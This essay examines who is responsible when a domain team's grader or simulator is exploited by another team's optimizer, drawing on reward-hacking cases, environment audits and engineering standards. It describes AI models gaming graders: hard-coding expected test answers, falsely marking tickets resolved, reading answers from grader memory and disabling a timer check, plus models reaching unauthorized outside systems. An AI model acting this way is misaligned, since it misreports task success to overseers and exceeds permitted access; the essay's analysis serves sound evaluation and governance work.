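# Who is responsible when one team writes the simulator or grader and another team optimizes against it

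## How the work is divided and what it means to own a failure

In many AI projects, one group writes a program that scores proposed solutions, and another group searches for whatever scores highest. The scoring program might be a simulator of a fusion reactor, a predictor of how a molecule will behave, or a set of tests for computer code. Subject experts, such as physicists, chemists or clinicians, usually write it, and machine-learning engineers usually run the search. Sometimes the search finds a solution that scores very well but is worthless in reality. Even then, the scientists may be right that their program was as accurate as they had claimed, and the engineers may be right that their search found the highest score.

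A *domain model* is a simulator, predictor or grader that encodes expert knowledge and returns a score for a proposed solution. The *grader* is the part of the domain model that decides how much credit an answer gets. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for high scores. Examples include evolutionary search, contestants competing on a leaderboard, a script that sorts a long list and keeps the top entries, and reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts itself by trial and reward. The *domain team* writes and validates the domain model, and the *optimizing team* chooses, runs and tunes the optimizer.

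A *specification failure* is a result that satisfies the score as written but not its intended purpose. An *exploit* is the particular way the optimizer used a fault or gap in the domain model to score highly and produce that result. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use "specification gaming" to mean nearly the same thing as specification failure, and they had collected around 60 examples. The optimizer doesn't need the cunning that "gaming" suggests, since it can find an exploit just by sorting a list.

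### From a purpose to a score

The steps are easiest to see in a project that went well. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, trained a controller for the 19 magnetic coils of the center's tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields.

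The purpose was to hold plasmas in shapes that physicists want to study. A designer turned this into written objectives for the plasma's current, position and outline. The domain model was a physics simulator called FGE, which computed how the plasma would respond to each command. The score was a single reward for each moment of simulated time, calculated by a formula that combined the objectives. The optimizer, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the controller on thousands of copies of the simulator, generally for one to three days. The finished controller then ran on the real machine without further tuning. In the basic test it held the plasma's outline with a typical error of 0.75 cm, while the researchers had considered 2 cm a reasonable target.

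In the usual division of labor, whoever wants the result states the purpose, the domain team builds the model, and the optimizing team runs the search. Writing the requirement and the scoring formula falls somewhere between them. What crosses the boundary can be thin: a program and a figure for its accuracy in one direction, a short list of winners in the other. Degrave and colleagues had more to work with. They knew of regions where the simulator represented the plasma poorly, and they built penalties and stopping conditions into the training so that the search would keep out. An engineer can't read that kind of knowledge off an average error. (For the simulator, the paper cites the EPFL doctoral thesis of Francesco Carpanese, who is also one of the paper's authors. That can't have hurt.)

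In other collaborations, more of the original purpose gets lost. For *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 data scientists and 6 biomedical scientists in 2017. In the ideal workflow, the biomedical scientists ask a question, the two sides translate it into a data-science question, the data scientists build a model to answer that, and everyone evaluates the result together. Much of the loss happened in translation. One group wanted to arrange treatment resources for sepsis patients, but their question became how long a patient would survive. A biomedical scientist on another project often wondered what the alternative translations were and found the process opaque. Mao and colleagues attribute part of this to training and incentives, since data scientists favor problems with a well-defined outcome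 and a standard measure of error, so questions tend to become prediction problems. The study is decent evidence that purposes get lost this way, but its sample is small, American and recruited through personal networks, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

### An example with solubility

In an invented example, a drug company wants compounds that dissolve well in water, because the body has trouble absorbing drugs that don't. Its chemists train a predictor on about 8,000 compounds with measured solubility. (This scale is realistic. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a solubility-prediction paper, uses standard datasets of 1,128 and 8,311 compounds.) The predictor takes a molecular structure and returns log S, the base-10 logarithm of the compound's maximum concentration in water, in moles per liter. The chemists test it on compounds left out of training and report a root-mean-square error of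 0.7 log units, meaning a typical prediction is off by a factor of about five.

They hand over the program along with that number. The engineers run it on a library of one million molecules and send the 100 with the highest predicted solubility to a laboratory, which makes them and measures how well they dissolve. Most dissolve far less well than predicted.

The chemists reported their figure honestly, and the engineers sorted the molecules correctly. But the figure describes molecules that weren't chosen for their predictions, whereas the engineers chose molecules only by their predictions. We can calculate how much of the disappointment this difference explains by itself, and the answer bears on whether anyone can divide the blame.

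*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) presents ether0, a language model that the research lab FutureHouse trained by reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry problems. In 115,977 of them, the model had to edit a molecule to raise or lower its solubility, and a trained predictor called KDESol computed the solubility used to judge the edit. The model can write molecules that are in no library, so it has much more freedom than a script that sorts existing ones. FutureHouse therefore also checked whether each proposed molecule looked plausible to synthesize. Undesirable chemical substructures still turned up in answers to some of the open-ended tasks. The researchers removed those answers from the data for the next training stage, and near the end of the final round of reinforcement learning they added a bonus for molecule quality to discourage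 the same substructures from recurring.

### Three kinds of fault

One kind of failure is a coding bug in the grader. Suppose the solubility program returns 99 whenever it can't read a structure, and nobody removes those rows before sorting. The top 100 will all be unreadable structures. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a bug in the simulator, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

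A proxy can leave out part of the purpose. If a company wants a drug and the score covers only solubility, a soluble poison gets full marks. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for chemistry, warns of high-scoring molecules that are unstable, toxic or difficult to synthesize. Krakovna and colleagues describe a well-known example from a Lego task. The researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm exploited this by flipping the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks, even though the reward code worked as written.

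A sound model can fail when it is used outside its range of validity, the set of inputs and uses for which somebody has shown it to be accurate enough. If nearly all of the 8,000 training compounds are small and the compound library contains some very large ones, the predictor will still return a number for each large one, but there will be little evidence to support it. Chemists call the range of validity the applicability domain. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), which presents a chemistry software package, states that a model's predictions are trustworthy only for molecules that resemble its training data. The package includes 11 ways to test for this, so a team that skips the test can't easily blame a lack of tools.

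*PairIT* (2026), a paper on improving molecules with a language model, shows what may be the same fault in a live optimizer. When the researchers removed the penalty for straying from the starting molecule, the system collapsed onto molecules that fooled the property predictor and barely resembled the ones it started from. When they restored the penalty, similarity recovered and activity, which the training rewarded, stayed high. Calling this an out-of-range failure is an inference, though, because distance from a starting molecule isn't the same as distance from the training data.

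Most people would send a coding bug back to the domain team and an omission back to whoever wrote the requirement. Teams are more likely to disagree about out-of-range use, because the chemists never vouched for those molecules and the engineers may never have heard that there was a limit. Krakovna and colleagues attribute all such behavior to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". That seems right about the algorithm, but it doesn't absolve the people who run it. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of task specification, so an optimizing team that picks the environment has written part of the specification.

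The same article explains why the engineers' defense is usually sincere. Someone whose job is to build better search algorithms sees a surprising loophole as a good sign, because finding it shows that the algorithm is strong, while the person who wanted the blocks stacked sees a failure. When a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate wrong solution that a weaker one would have missed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a blog post, says more generally that optimization power "finds new cracks in our defenses that we never thought of". A domain model can therefore work well for years and then fail after an upgrade to the optimizer, even if the chemists haven't changed their code.

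### Five meanings of "own"

When the laboratory results come in, somebody at the drug company will ask who owns the failure. They might mean who caused it, who had the duty to prevent it, or who has to repair it, answer for it or pay for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, but has no separate category for repair. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarized in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), includes repair under duty with the question "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" Combining the two obscures a real difference, since the person who should have prevented a failure may not be able to fix it.

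It is easiest to establish who **caused** the failure, but this settles the least about who is responsible. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The gap between predicted and measured solubility needed both a predictor with errors and a search that picked the highest predictions. Removing either one would largely close the gap, so both teams caused it.

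**The duty to prevent** it depends on who had which job. If the project plan assigned the project manager to confirm that the chosen molecules lay within the predictor's range, the duty was the manager's, even though the manager wrote neither program. The duty may still have been unfair. Porter and colleagues ask that such a duty be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the manager knows no chemistry and has a delivery date to meet, the duty fails at least two of those conditions. Real plans often don't assign this duty to anyone. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, lists ways role responsibility goes wrong: nobody assigns it, two people have it, or nobody communicates it.

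**Repair** is the chemists' job in this example because they hold the measurements and only they can retrain the predictor. This is true even if the whole company agrees that the engineers should have known better.

**Answering** for the failure means facing someone entitled to ask about it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out Bovens's definition of accountability, which *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, also builds on. Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. At the drug company, the research director answers to the board but may deserve no blame. For Porter and colleagues, blame requires that a person was a cause, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of some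 duty or standard of care. Foresight matters a good deal here, because an engineer who knows that picking the highest predictions favors those that are too high by chance has a weaker defense than one who has never come across the idea.

The company **pays**, since it has already bought the synthesis of 100 useless compounds. In law, negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong without having done anything itself.

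People easily confuse these meanings in a meeting, and "your model caused it" soon becomes "so you fix it, out of your budget". Porter and colleagues insist that causation is necessary for blame and liability but never sufficient. Some investigators worry enough about cause being taken as blame that NHS England, in guidance on patient safety incidents quoted in the same paper, tells them to avoid the word "cause" altogether.

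### Three arrangements

Sometimes one team does both jobs. Mayk Caldas Ramos and Andrew White developed KDESol, the solubility predictor used for ether0, and also co-wrote the ether0 paper. Knowledge of the predictor's weak spots didn't have to pass between teams, and people who saw strange substructures could change the reward themselves. The drawback is probably that no separate team asks awkward questions.

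The drug company's two teams belong to one organization. Their shared boss can assign the missing duty or move a chemist into the engineers' office for a month, and their shared budget makes the question of who pays much less contentious. The small groups that Mao and colleagues studied depended on timely communication, in one case through weekly video meetings and frequent email. They often had no dedicated manager, and their decisions were scattered across documents, slides and chat messages. AI developers also use the single-organization arrangement. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people for the research group Epoch AI in 2026, report that developers are building more of their own training environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores it.

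When the two teams belong to different organizations, a contract or a set of competition rules takes the place of a shared boss. DeepMind and EPFL worked across organizations by forming a joint research team. Public data challenges are looser arrangements. The organizers whom Mao and colleagues interviewed could spend months planning one, including a trial run to make sure that the question was answerable, and then watched contestants copy the leading entry and tweak it for a slightly better score. These projects usually lasted three or four months and rarely led to another, so by the time anybody finds a fault, the people who ran the optimizers may be gone. Companies that sell training environments can't always see what customers do with them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much for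 generating examples of good work. A domain team in that position can't test its grader against the optimizer that the customer will run on it.

If the chemists in the example had been a separate firm, the figure of 0.7 would have been a term of sale. The chemists would have met it, and the buyer would have paid for the 100 compounds.

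## The case for holding each of the two teams responsible

Language model developers buy training environments, including graders, from specialized startups and from older firms that used to supply mainly hand-labeled data. Barber and Denain heard in their interviews that contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Most tasks, each consisting of an instruction to the model and the grader that scores its attempts, cost $200 to $2,000. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

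Some people who work with these environments hold the team that wrote the grader responsible for its faults. Others hold the team that ran the optimizer responsible for what it found, since the fault did no damage until they ran it. The two sides disagree mostly about who should prevent and repair faults, though money is often involved too.

### The authors of the grader own its faults

In *I Don't Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro* (2026), Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, bluntly tells sellers that researchers don't want their broken environments. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own training data by acting in the environment, and it learns from every action and reward. If the environment is broken, the model learns the wrong things, and the buyer may have to throw the training run away.

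In one of her examples, a model learns sales work in a simulated customer database that, under heavy load, returns records from several minutes ago. The model loses reward for sensible decisions based on these outdated records, so it learns to send friendly emails and leave the sales pipeline alone. She calls this fault a stale cache. In a second example, which she calls a reward hack, the grader for a coding task checks only whether the tests pass. The model learns to read the tests and write the expected answers straight into the program, which fails on the first real input. In a third, which she calls the false resolution, a customer-support grader rewards changing a ticket from open to resolved, and the model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem.

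Some of the other faults on her list are harder to notice. An environment may not fully reset between attempts, so the model gets credit or blame for something that happened in an earlier one. Or it may offer a shortcut button that the real product lacks. In each case, somebody wrote the faulty software before the optimizer ran against it. The buyer might never have found the trick with the tests if it had searched less aggressively, but that restraint would not fix an environment that fails to reset.

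Auriel W's rule of thumb is that a team with an environment failure rate above 5% has an environment problem and should fix it before working on the model. She doesn't derive the number, which seems to come from her experience reading thousands of *trajectories*, the full records of what a model did during one attempt at a task. The rule makes sense as advice about what to fix first, but it helps less in assigning responsibility, because somebody has to read trajectories to tell the environment's failures from the model's, and after an environment is sold, the buyer holds the trajectories that matter.

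Buyers' priorities fit this first view. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to exploits as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to using exploits over the previous year. One researcher's standard was that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". A founder of an environment company treated checking a grader against exploits as the seller's job, and said it takes "many many iterations".

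The economics also give buyers a reason to be angry. Barber and Denain compare the price of a task with roughly $2,400 of computing spent on training with it. That figure comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, who write for Mechanize, a company that builds environments. They assumed that a model would soon produce 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, that a developer would run 64 attempts at each task, and that a million tokens cost $15, the retail price of output from the model Grok 4:

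500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per task per training run

Five uses of the task over its lifetime bring the total to $2,400. A worthless $200 task therefore wastes twelve times its price in computing, and a full refund would barely offset the loss. The estimate deserves some suspicion because it was a projection, it uses retail prices for computing, and Mechanize gains if developers pay more for tasks. With the 100,000 tokens that Erdil and colleagues said were typical when they wrote, the lifetime cost falls to $480, which is still more than twice the task's $200 price.

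A seller who saves a few hundred dollars by checking a task less can impose a larger loss on the buyer, which is a good reason to make sellers bear some of that loss. But the buyer also has more at stake than the seller, and so has more reason to check the task before training on it.

### What careful authors miss

A team can work carefully and still produce a bad grader. 1a3orn, in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), cites FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity, but Epoch found errors in about a third of the official solutions. FrontierMath is a test and wasn't meant for training, but a model trained on those faulty problems could have earned credit only by getting around the grader. 1a3orn also cites OpenAI's audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks. In 18.8%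 of the audited tasks, the tests checked for functions not mentioned in the instructions.

Blaming the mathematicians would be harsh. Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame include falling short of some standard of care, and expert peer review is a fairly high standard. Correcting the answer key would still be the mathematicians' job, because few machine-learning engineers could work out the right answers. So the first view is much more convincing about repair than about blame.

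Domain experts may also not know what a search can do. *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, an earlier post by Auriel W, describes a case that the evaluation group METR caught in 2025. A model that was supposed to write fast code instead traced the chain of running functions, found the correct answer already in the grader's memory, and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes a timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the code appeared to run very fast. A physicist could write a flawless simulator without ever thinking of either trick.

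An experienced software engineer might think of both. But one founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more than machine-learning skill for creating tasks. If sellers hire on that basis, they will get people who know what a good answer looks like, but they will need someone else to work out how a model could fake one.

A team that writes an environment can't plausibly plead ignorance of well-known exploits. Many coding tasks start from an old version of a real project, and if the seller leaves the project's later history in the files, the model can look up the fix. A researcher told Barber and Denain that sellers must, at a minimum, guard against this. Yet CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two-thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information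 through their version history. CMLKevin and Sun want to persuade developers of the value of an auditing team, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

A more awkward difficulty with the first view is that the optimizing team may have written the grader. Auriel W's *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job* criticizes rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) that "an ML engineer or data contractor" writes after an afternoon of searching the web. Such a rubric for legal contracts might check for the expected sections and a reasonable word count, while a senior lawyer would check whether the clause limiting liability is enforceable and whether the governing law suits the jurisdiction. A model trained on that rubric learns to write contracts that impress people who aren't lawyers.

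Sometimes the buyer writes the specification and the seller only fills it. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, a commentator's blog post, describes developers that have their own environments and ask sellers for material to fit. A seller who meets a bad specification exactly has a decent defense. Buyers also push graders toward whatever a program can check quickly, because an optimizer needs a score for every attempt and a senior lawyer can't read them all. The result can be a grader like IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions. It checks features such as word counts and forbidden characters, so a model told to avoid the letter "c" can pass with incoherent text.

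Auriel W doesn't leave the problem to sellers alone either. She advises the whole team training the model to keep revising its rubrics together, starting from a version that practitioners in the field got roughly right.

### The optimizing team owns what its search finds

The opposing view is that the optimizing team is responsible because it controls the run. It decides how hard to search, holds the trajectories, and can stop the run. The seller can do none of these things and, as Barber and Denain found, doesn't always know what the buyer is using the environment for.

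Deciding how hard to search partly means deciding how difficult the tasks should be. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Choosing hard tasks makes sense because common training methods compare different attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from the comparison if every attempt gets the same score. One interviewee would drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

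But difficulty changes how much damage a faulty grader does. Suppose a grader gives undeserved credit on 5% of attempts, the rate at which Auriel W would stop and fix the environment. If the model honestly solves the task on another 2.5% of attempts, two out of every three rewards are undeserved, and training reinforces those attempts as strongly as the real solutions. If it honestly solves the task on 25% of attempts, only one reward in six is undeserved. The seller's grader is equally faulty in both cases, but the optimizing team chose the difficulty.

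*we need to rl less* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends roughly that change, with training on tasks that a model passes about once in four tries. It argues that developers train models so hard that getting a good score crowds out everything else the models had learned about how to behave. The replies are skeptical. One reader asks whether anybody has compared training on tasks with a 25% success rate and tasks with a 1.5% rate, which seems to be the right question. Another says that persistence makes these models useful, and describes asking Anthropic's Fable how a feature of a video game worked. Nobody on the internet seemed to know, so the model downloaded 84 megabytes of the game's decompiled code and worked it out. "Good luck getting people to give up capabilities", this reader concludes. That prediction is probably right, but it also supports the case against the optimizing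 team, which accepts a higher risk of exploits in exchange for a more capable model.

The optimizing team also chooses the mixture of environments, and 1a3orn argues that a mixture can be faulty even if each part looks fine to its seller. In a coding environment with no simulated user, a model that gets stuck and says so can never earn a reward, so training favors pressing on by any available means. The optimizing team can add environments that reward the model for reporting, say, that a file doesn't exist. But if the model always discovers the missing file early in those environments, it may learn to give up either early or not at all. Other sellers will have their own ideas about when a model should ask for help, and without a consistent rule to learn, the model may keep going.

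1a3orn admits having no direct evidence that environments disagree in this way and calls the whole explanation speculative. The explanation is much stronger as a claim about who could detect such disagreement, because no single seller sees the other sellers' environments.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an experiment recounted by 1a3orn, gives better evidence that a perfect grader isn't enough. Researchers had a model solve Python programming problems and told it that tailoring its code to incorrect tests was acceptable. They removed every solution that did this, checked much of the remaining data by hand, and trained a model on what was left, without the permissive instruction. After training, the model exploited tests far more often than before. The people who wrote the instruction and chose the training data could have done something about this, but a team writing the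 grader would have had nothing to fix, since no exploit in the final data was rewarded.

### Holding the trajectories and reading them

The optimizing team stores the trajectories from a training run but can't read most of them. Auriel W says that reading ten trajectories takes her around 90 minutes. At that speed, reading all 64 attempts at one task would take nearly ten hours, and a developer may train on thousands of tasks.

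Still, a team can read a sample, and Auriel W complains that many teams don't read any. She describes an invented startup whose model scores 81% on its tests and then infuriates customers within three days. Half the team wants to retrain it with more data and the other half says the tests were wrong, but "nobody has opened a single trajectory". CMLKevin and Sun say employees of Chinese developers told them that too few people check environments, because project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities and won't accept any slowdown. If that is accurate, those developers have chosen not to look, and they can't put all of the blame on the companies that sold them the environments.

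The power to stop a run is more clear-cut. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after seeing signs of exploits. It restarted from an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments. An outside seller could not have thrown away the training. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and asked their owners to test and fix what they had built. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including exploits, broken tasks and wrong settings, and put them back into use only after repair.

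Anthropic thus gave the repairs to the authors and kept the decision about training for itself, which seems sensible. Flawed environments still stayed in training longer than they should have, because human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in showing that it acted, but its admission about the reviewers is unflattering.

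### Answers that engineers can't judge

The second view works best for software, where the engineers running the search can recognize a cheat. Any competent programmer who finds the expected test answers typed into a file will know that the code is cheating. In chemistry, spotting the problem can take specialist training. When ether0, FutureHouse's chemistry model, produced molecules with undesirable substructures, an engineer without that training would have seen only valid structures with high scores.

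Auriel W's checklist for reading trajectories has the same problem. As one test, she suggests asking whether you could solve the task yourself with the information the model had, and blaming the environment if you couldn't. This works well for a bug in a web application, but an engineer who can't control the shape of a plasma or draft an enforceable contract will always answer "no" and learn nothing about the environment.

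The objection is serious, but the optimizing team's inability to always recognize a worthless answer doesn't entitle it to accept answers unchecked. In the solubility example, the engineers could have sent the top 100 molecules to the chemists before paying a laboratory to make them. To do that, they only needed to recognize that they didn't know chemistry. If the chemists had reviewed and approved the list, the engineers would have a far better defense.

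The chemists can't review the winning results until the engineers share them. So the optimizing team has to act first by showing its results to the domain team, even where only the domain team can evaluate them.

### Who misspecified the reward?

Engineers call most of these failures "reward hacking", but some critics think the name is a mistake. Like Krakovna and colleagues, they blame the specification, not the algorithm. On this view, complaining about a reward hack is like correctly solving an equation with Newton's method, a standard procedure, and then objecting to the solution when the problem is in the equation.

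OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a failure "where you misspecify your reward function". OpenAI was running its own experiments, so "you" covered everyone involved. Now one company may write the grader and another may run the training, so it matters which of them "you" refers to.

The buyer can change the equation that the grader's author wrote, so the argument may not implicate the author alone. The buyer may add a program that monitors the model's reasoning, a second model that predicts what people would approve of, or a penalty for straying too far from a starting point. The optimizer then responds to the combination. If the exploit depends on how these parts interact, the seller of one part may be unable to reproduce it.

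Another of the critics' claims is harder on the optimizing team. They say nobody can write a score for a complicated task that is right for every possible behavior, because nobody knows in advance what all the behaviors will be. Any grader will therefore have gaps that a stronger search can find. If so, the grader's author can't have a duty to supply one without gaps, since Porter and colleagues ask that a duty be achievable. But the team that doubles the amount of search knows or ought to know that it is searching an imperfect score.

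That reasoning could excuse far too much. Many gaps in graders have nothing to do with the limits of human foresight. Everybody who works in customer support knows that clicking "resolve" doesn't solve a customer's problem, but somebody left that knowledge out of the score. The impossibility of a perfect grader is a defense for an author who missed an obscure trick after a serious effort, but not for one who rewarded clicking "resolve".

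Auriel W classifies reward hacking differently in two posts. In the post on broken environments, she treats it as one of the main classes of environment failure. In her earlier checklist, she files it under "training" and says that the environment is fine in such cases. Yet the remedies she lists there include two changes to the grader: a stronger rubric and tests designed to catch exploits. So a team could follow the checklist, decide that it has a training problem, and then have to ask the grader's author to fix it. Perhaps she changed her mind between the two posts, or perhaps the line between environment and training is too blurry to help much in deciding who is to blame.

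After their models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their training environments as a source of the problem, Fortune (2026) reported. The environments may well have been a cause, but people built them, accepted them and trained models on them, and those people, unlike an environment, can have a duty to prevent such problems.

### What a sale could settle

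A contract could settle much of this by stating who tests the grader, against what kind of optimizer, and who pays if it fails. Barber and Denain report prices and quality criteria but quote no acceptance terms or warranties. The criteria they report would make weak terms. A minimum pass rate of 2–3% shows that a task isn't hopeless, but a model that has found an exploit will also pass, so an exploitable grader may meet the requirement more easily than a sound one. One founder mentioned having a second person solve a task blind when no model can. This shows the task is possible but gives little evidence of whether the grader would also accept a fake solution.

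Anthropic has published something closer to acceptance terms, but only for outside organizations that run cybersecurity tests on its models. Before a test begins, the partner should check that the environment is sealed off from the internet, have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. The partner should then monitor the test continuously. Anthropic asked for these commitments after internet access was mistakenly left open in a third-party environment. The list gives most of the preventive work to the partner, which makes sense because the partner both builds the environment and runs the model in it. Someone who sells a training environment only builds it, so the same list couldn't simply go into a contract of sale. The list also doesn't cover who pays when a partner follows every step and something still goes wrong.

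Secrecy makes such a contract harder to write. Barber and Denain say developers build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A developer that buys from outside has the same reason to tell the seller as little as possible about which model it will train, how many attempts it will run and what else is in the training mixture. The seller has to guess what kind of search the grader must withstand, and the less the buyer discloses, the weaker the buyer's complaint when the guess is wrong. In the solubility example, a separate firm of chemists that never heard about the million molecules could hardly have done anything differently. If the firm had known, it should at least have warned the buyer that its accuracy figure wouldn't cover the top 100.

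## The case for one named owner of the combined system

Suppose the chemists never hear about the million molecules, and the engineers never hear that the accuracy figure has limits. Each team can do its own job well, and the company will still buy 100 useless compounds, because nobody is responsible for putting those two facts together.

A third view of responsibility addresses this gap with a *named owner*, one person or team answerable for the domain model and the optimizer working together. The chemists would still have to report their errors honestly, and the engineers would still have to run the search properly. The owner would have to find out what happens when this particular search is run against this particular predictor, and decide whether to go ahead.

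Spacecraft engineers, banks and carmakers have faced a similar problem for decades, because one group often uses a model or part that came from another. All three fields have written rules for the handover, but nobody wrote them with an optimizer in mind, so they apply imperfectly here.

### Permitted uses at NASA

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), or NASA-STD-7009B, grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Most of its 43 requirements are to record something. Developers record a model's intended use before they build it. When they finish, they record its permissible uses, which are the purposes NASA formally allows, given the model's assumptions and the tests it has passed. Anyone who later wants to run the model writes down a proposed use, and the project compares that use with the permissible ones before accepting or rejecting it.

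NASA's closest term for a model's range of validity is its "domain of validation". People may use a model outside that domain if they attach a warning to the results that states what kind of limit they exceeded, by how much, and the probable effect on the results.

Whoever makes the final decision must also receive an estimate of the uncertainty or a clear statement that no estimate exists. The report to them lists known defects and the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model. NASA recommends including dissenting technical opinions too. Developers must record the units of every quantity. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of mismatched units.

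The standard requires project managers to identify and record who is responsible for meeting each requirement, but it doesn't require this to be one person. A separate official, the delegated technical authority, must make sure that certain requirements have appropriate outcomes, including the one to compare proposed and permissible uses. That official must also approve any departure from the standard. So a NASA project could divide the work among a dozen people, but its managers would still have to record who was responsible for the comparison that nobody made at the drug company.

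That comparison might not have saved the drug company, because NASA defines the validated region by a model's inputs. If all 100 winning molecules resembled the training compounds, a hurried reviewer could approve the list without noticing that the engineers had picked the molecules for their high predicted solubility. A better reviewer would see that estimating a compound's solubility and finding the 100 highest estimates in a million are different uses of the model. The standard provides a place to record this difference, but the reviewer has to notice it first. The standard also requires the level of quality to be assessed and reported, but sets no minimum.

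### Model owners at banks

Banks use models to decide on loans, price securities and estimate possible losses. A 2011 document known as SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on these models for fifteen years. The FDIC (2024), a federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 has the clearest description of a named owner in any of the three fields. Developers build the model and business units use it, but the model owner has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" and must ensure that others have developed, validated and approved the model properly.

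Validators look for flaws in the model. They should generally have had no part in developing or using it, and no stake in whether it passes. Control staff can restrict its use, and internal auditors check that everyone has followed the process. The bank also keeps an inventory that lists the people responsible for each model, any restrictions on its use, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid.

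The guidance gives a good reason why a bank can't rely on users to find a model's faults. Users who lose money because of a model will question it, but they are less likely to question a result that benefits them and may take favorable results as a sign that the model is safe. An optimizing team is in much the same position when its search returns a suspiciously high score. This is probably the best argument for putting the owner, or at least the reviewer, outside the optimizing team.

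In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 document with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which no longer uses the term "model owner". It recommends naming the individuals responsible for key activities, from development through validation and monitoring, and it keeps the idea of challenge by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. It also notes that a sound model working as designed can be very risky if somebody misuses it.

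The new guidance is much less binding. Banks won't face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They say the changes reflect supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. They don't say that named owners had failed, and they give no figures on whether banks that had them lost less money. The revision is therefore weak evidence either way on whether having a named owner helps, but it shows that a regulator can drop the title and keep most of the duties.

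The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they plan to ask for public comments on how banks use such systems. For now, if a bank trained a language model against its own credit-risk predictor, much as FutureHouse trained ether0 against a solubility predictor, the guidance would cover the predictor but not the language model. The bank could follow the guidance fully and validate only the predictor.

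### Parts for an unknown car

A company that makes brake controllers may design one before it knows which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), allows this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier has to design the part around assumptions about the future vehicle, and whoever puts it into a real vehicle must then confirm that the assumptions are true there. The supplier puts its conditions in a document that the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, calls a safety manual.

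Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues argue in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the standard gives too little guidance on recording and checking these assumptions. They propose pairing each assumption about a part's surroundings with the behavior the part guarantees if that assumption holds. Some pairs must hold wherever the part is used, while others hold only in certain settings. Their example is software that positions the lifting arm on two different construction machines. Its accuracy may depend on the machine's physical properties, so the supplier can't honestly promise one figure for both. The chemists' 0.7 is also a conditional guarantee, but they handed it over without the condition.

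Secrecy makes contracts for training environments hard to write, and this arrangement could help. A seller can state the conditions its grader relies on without knowing which model the buyer will train. For example, the grader may rely on the model being unable to read the project's version history or inspect the grader's memory. The buyer can check both conditions privately. If it doesn't, it will find it hard to blame the seller for an exploit that worked because one of them didn't hold.

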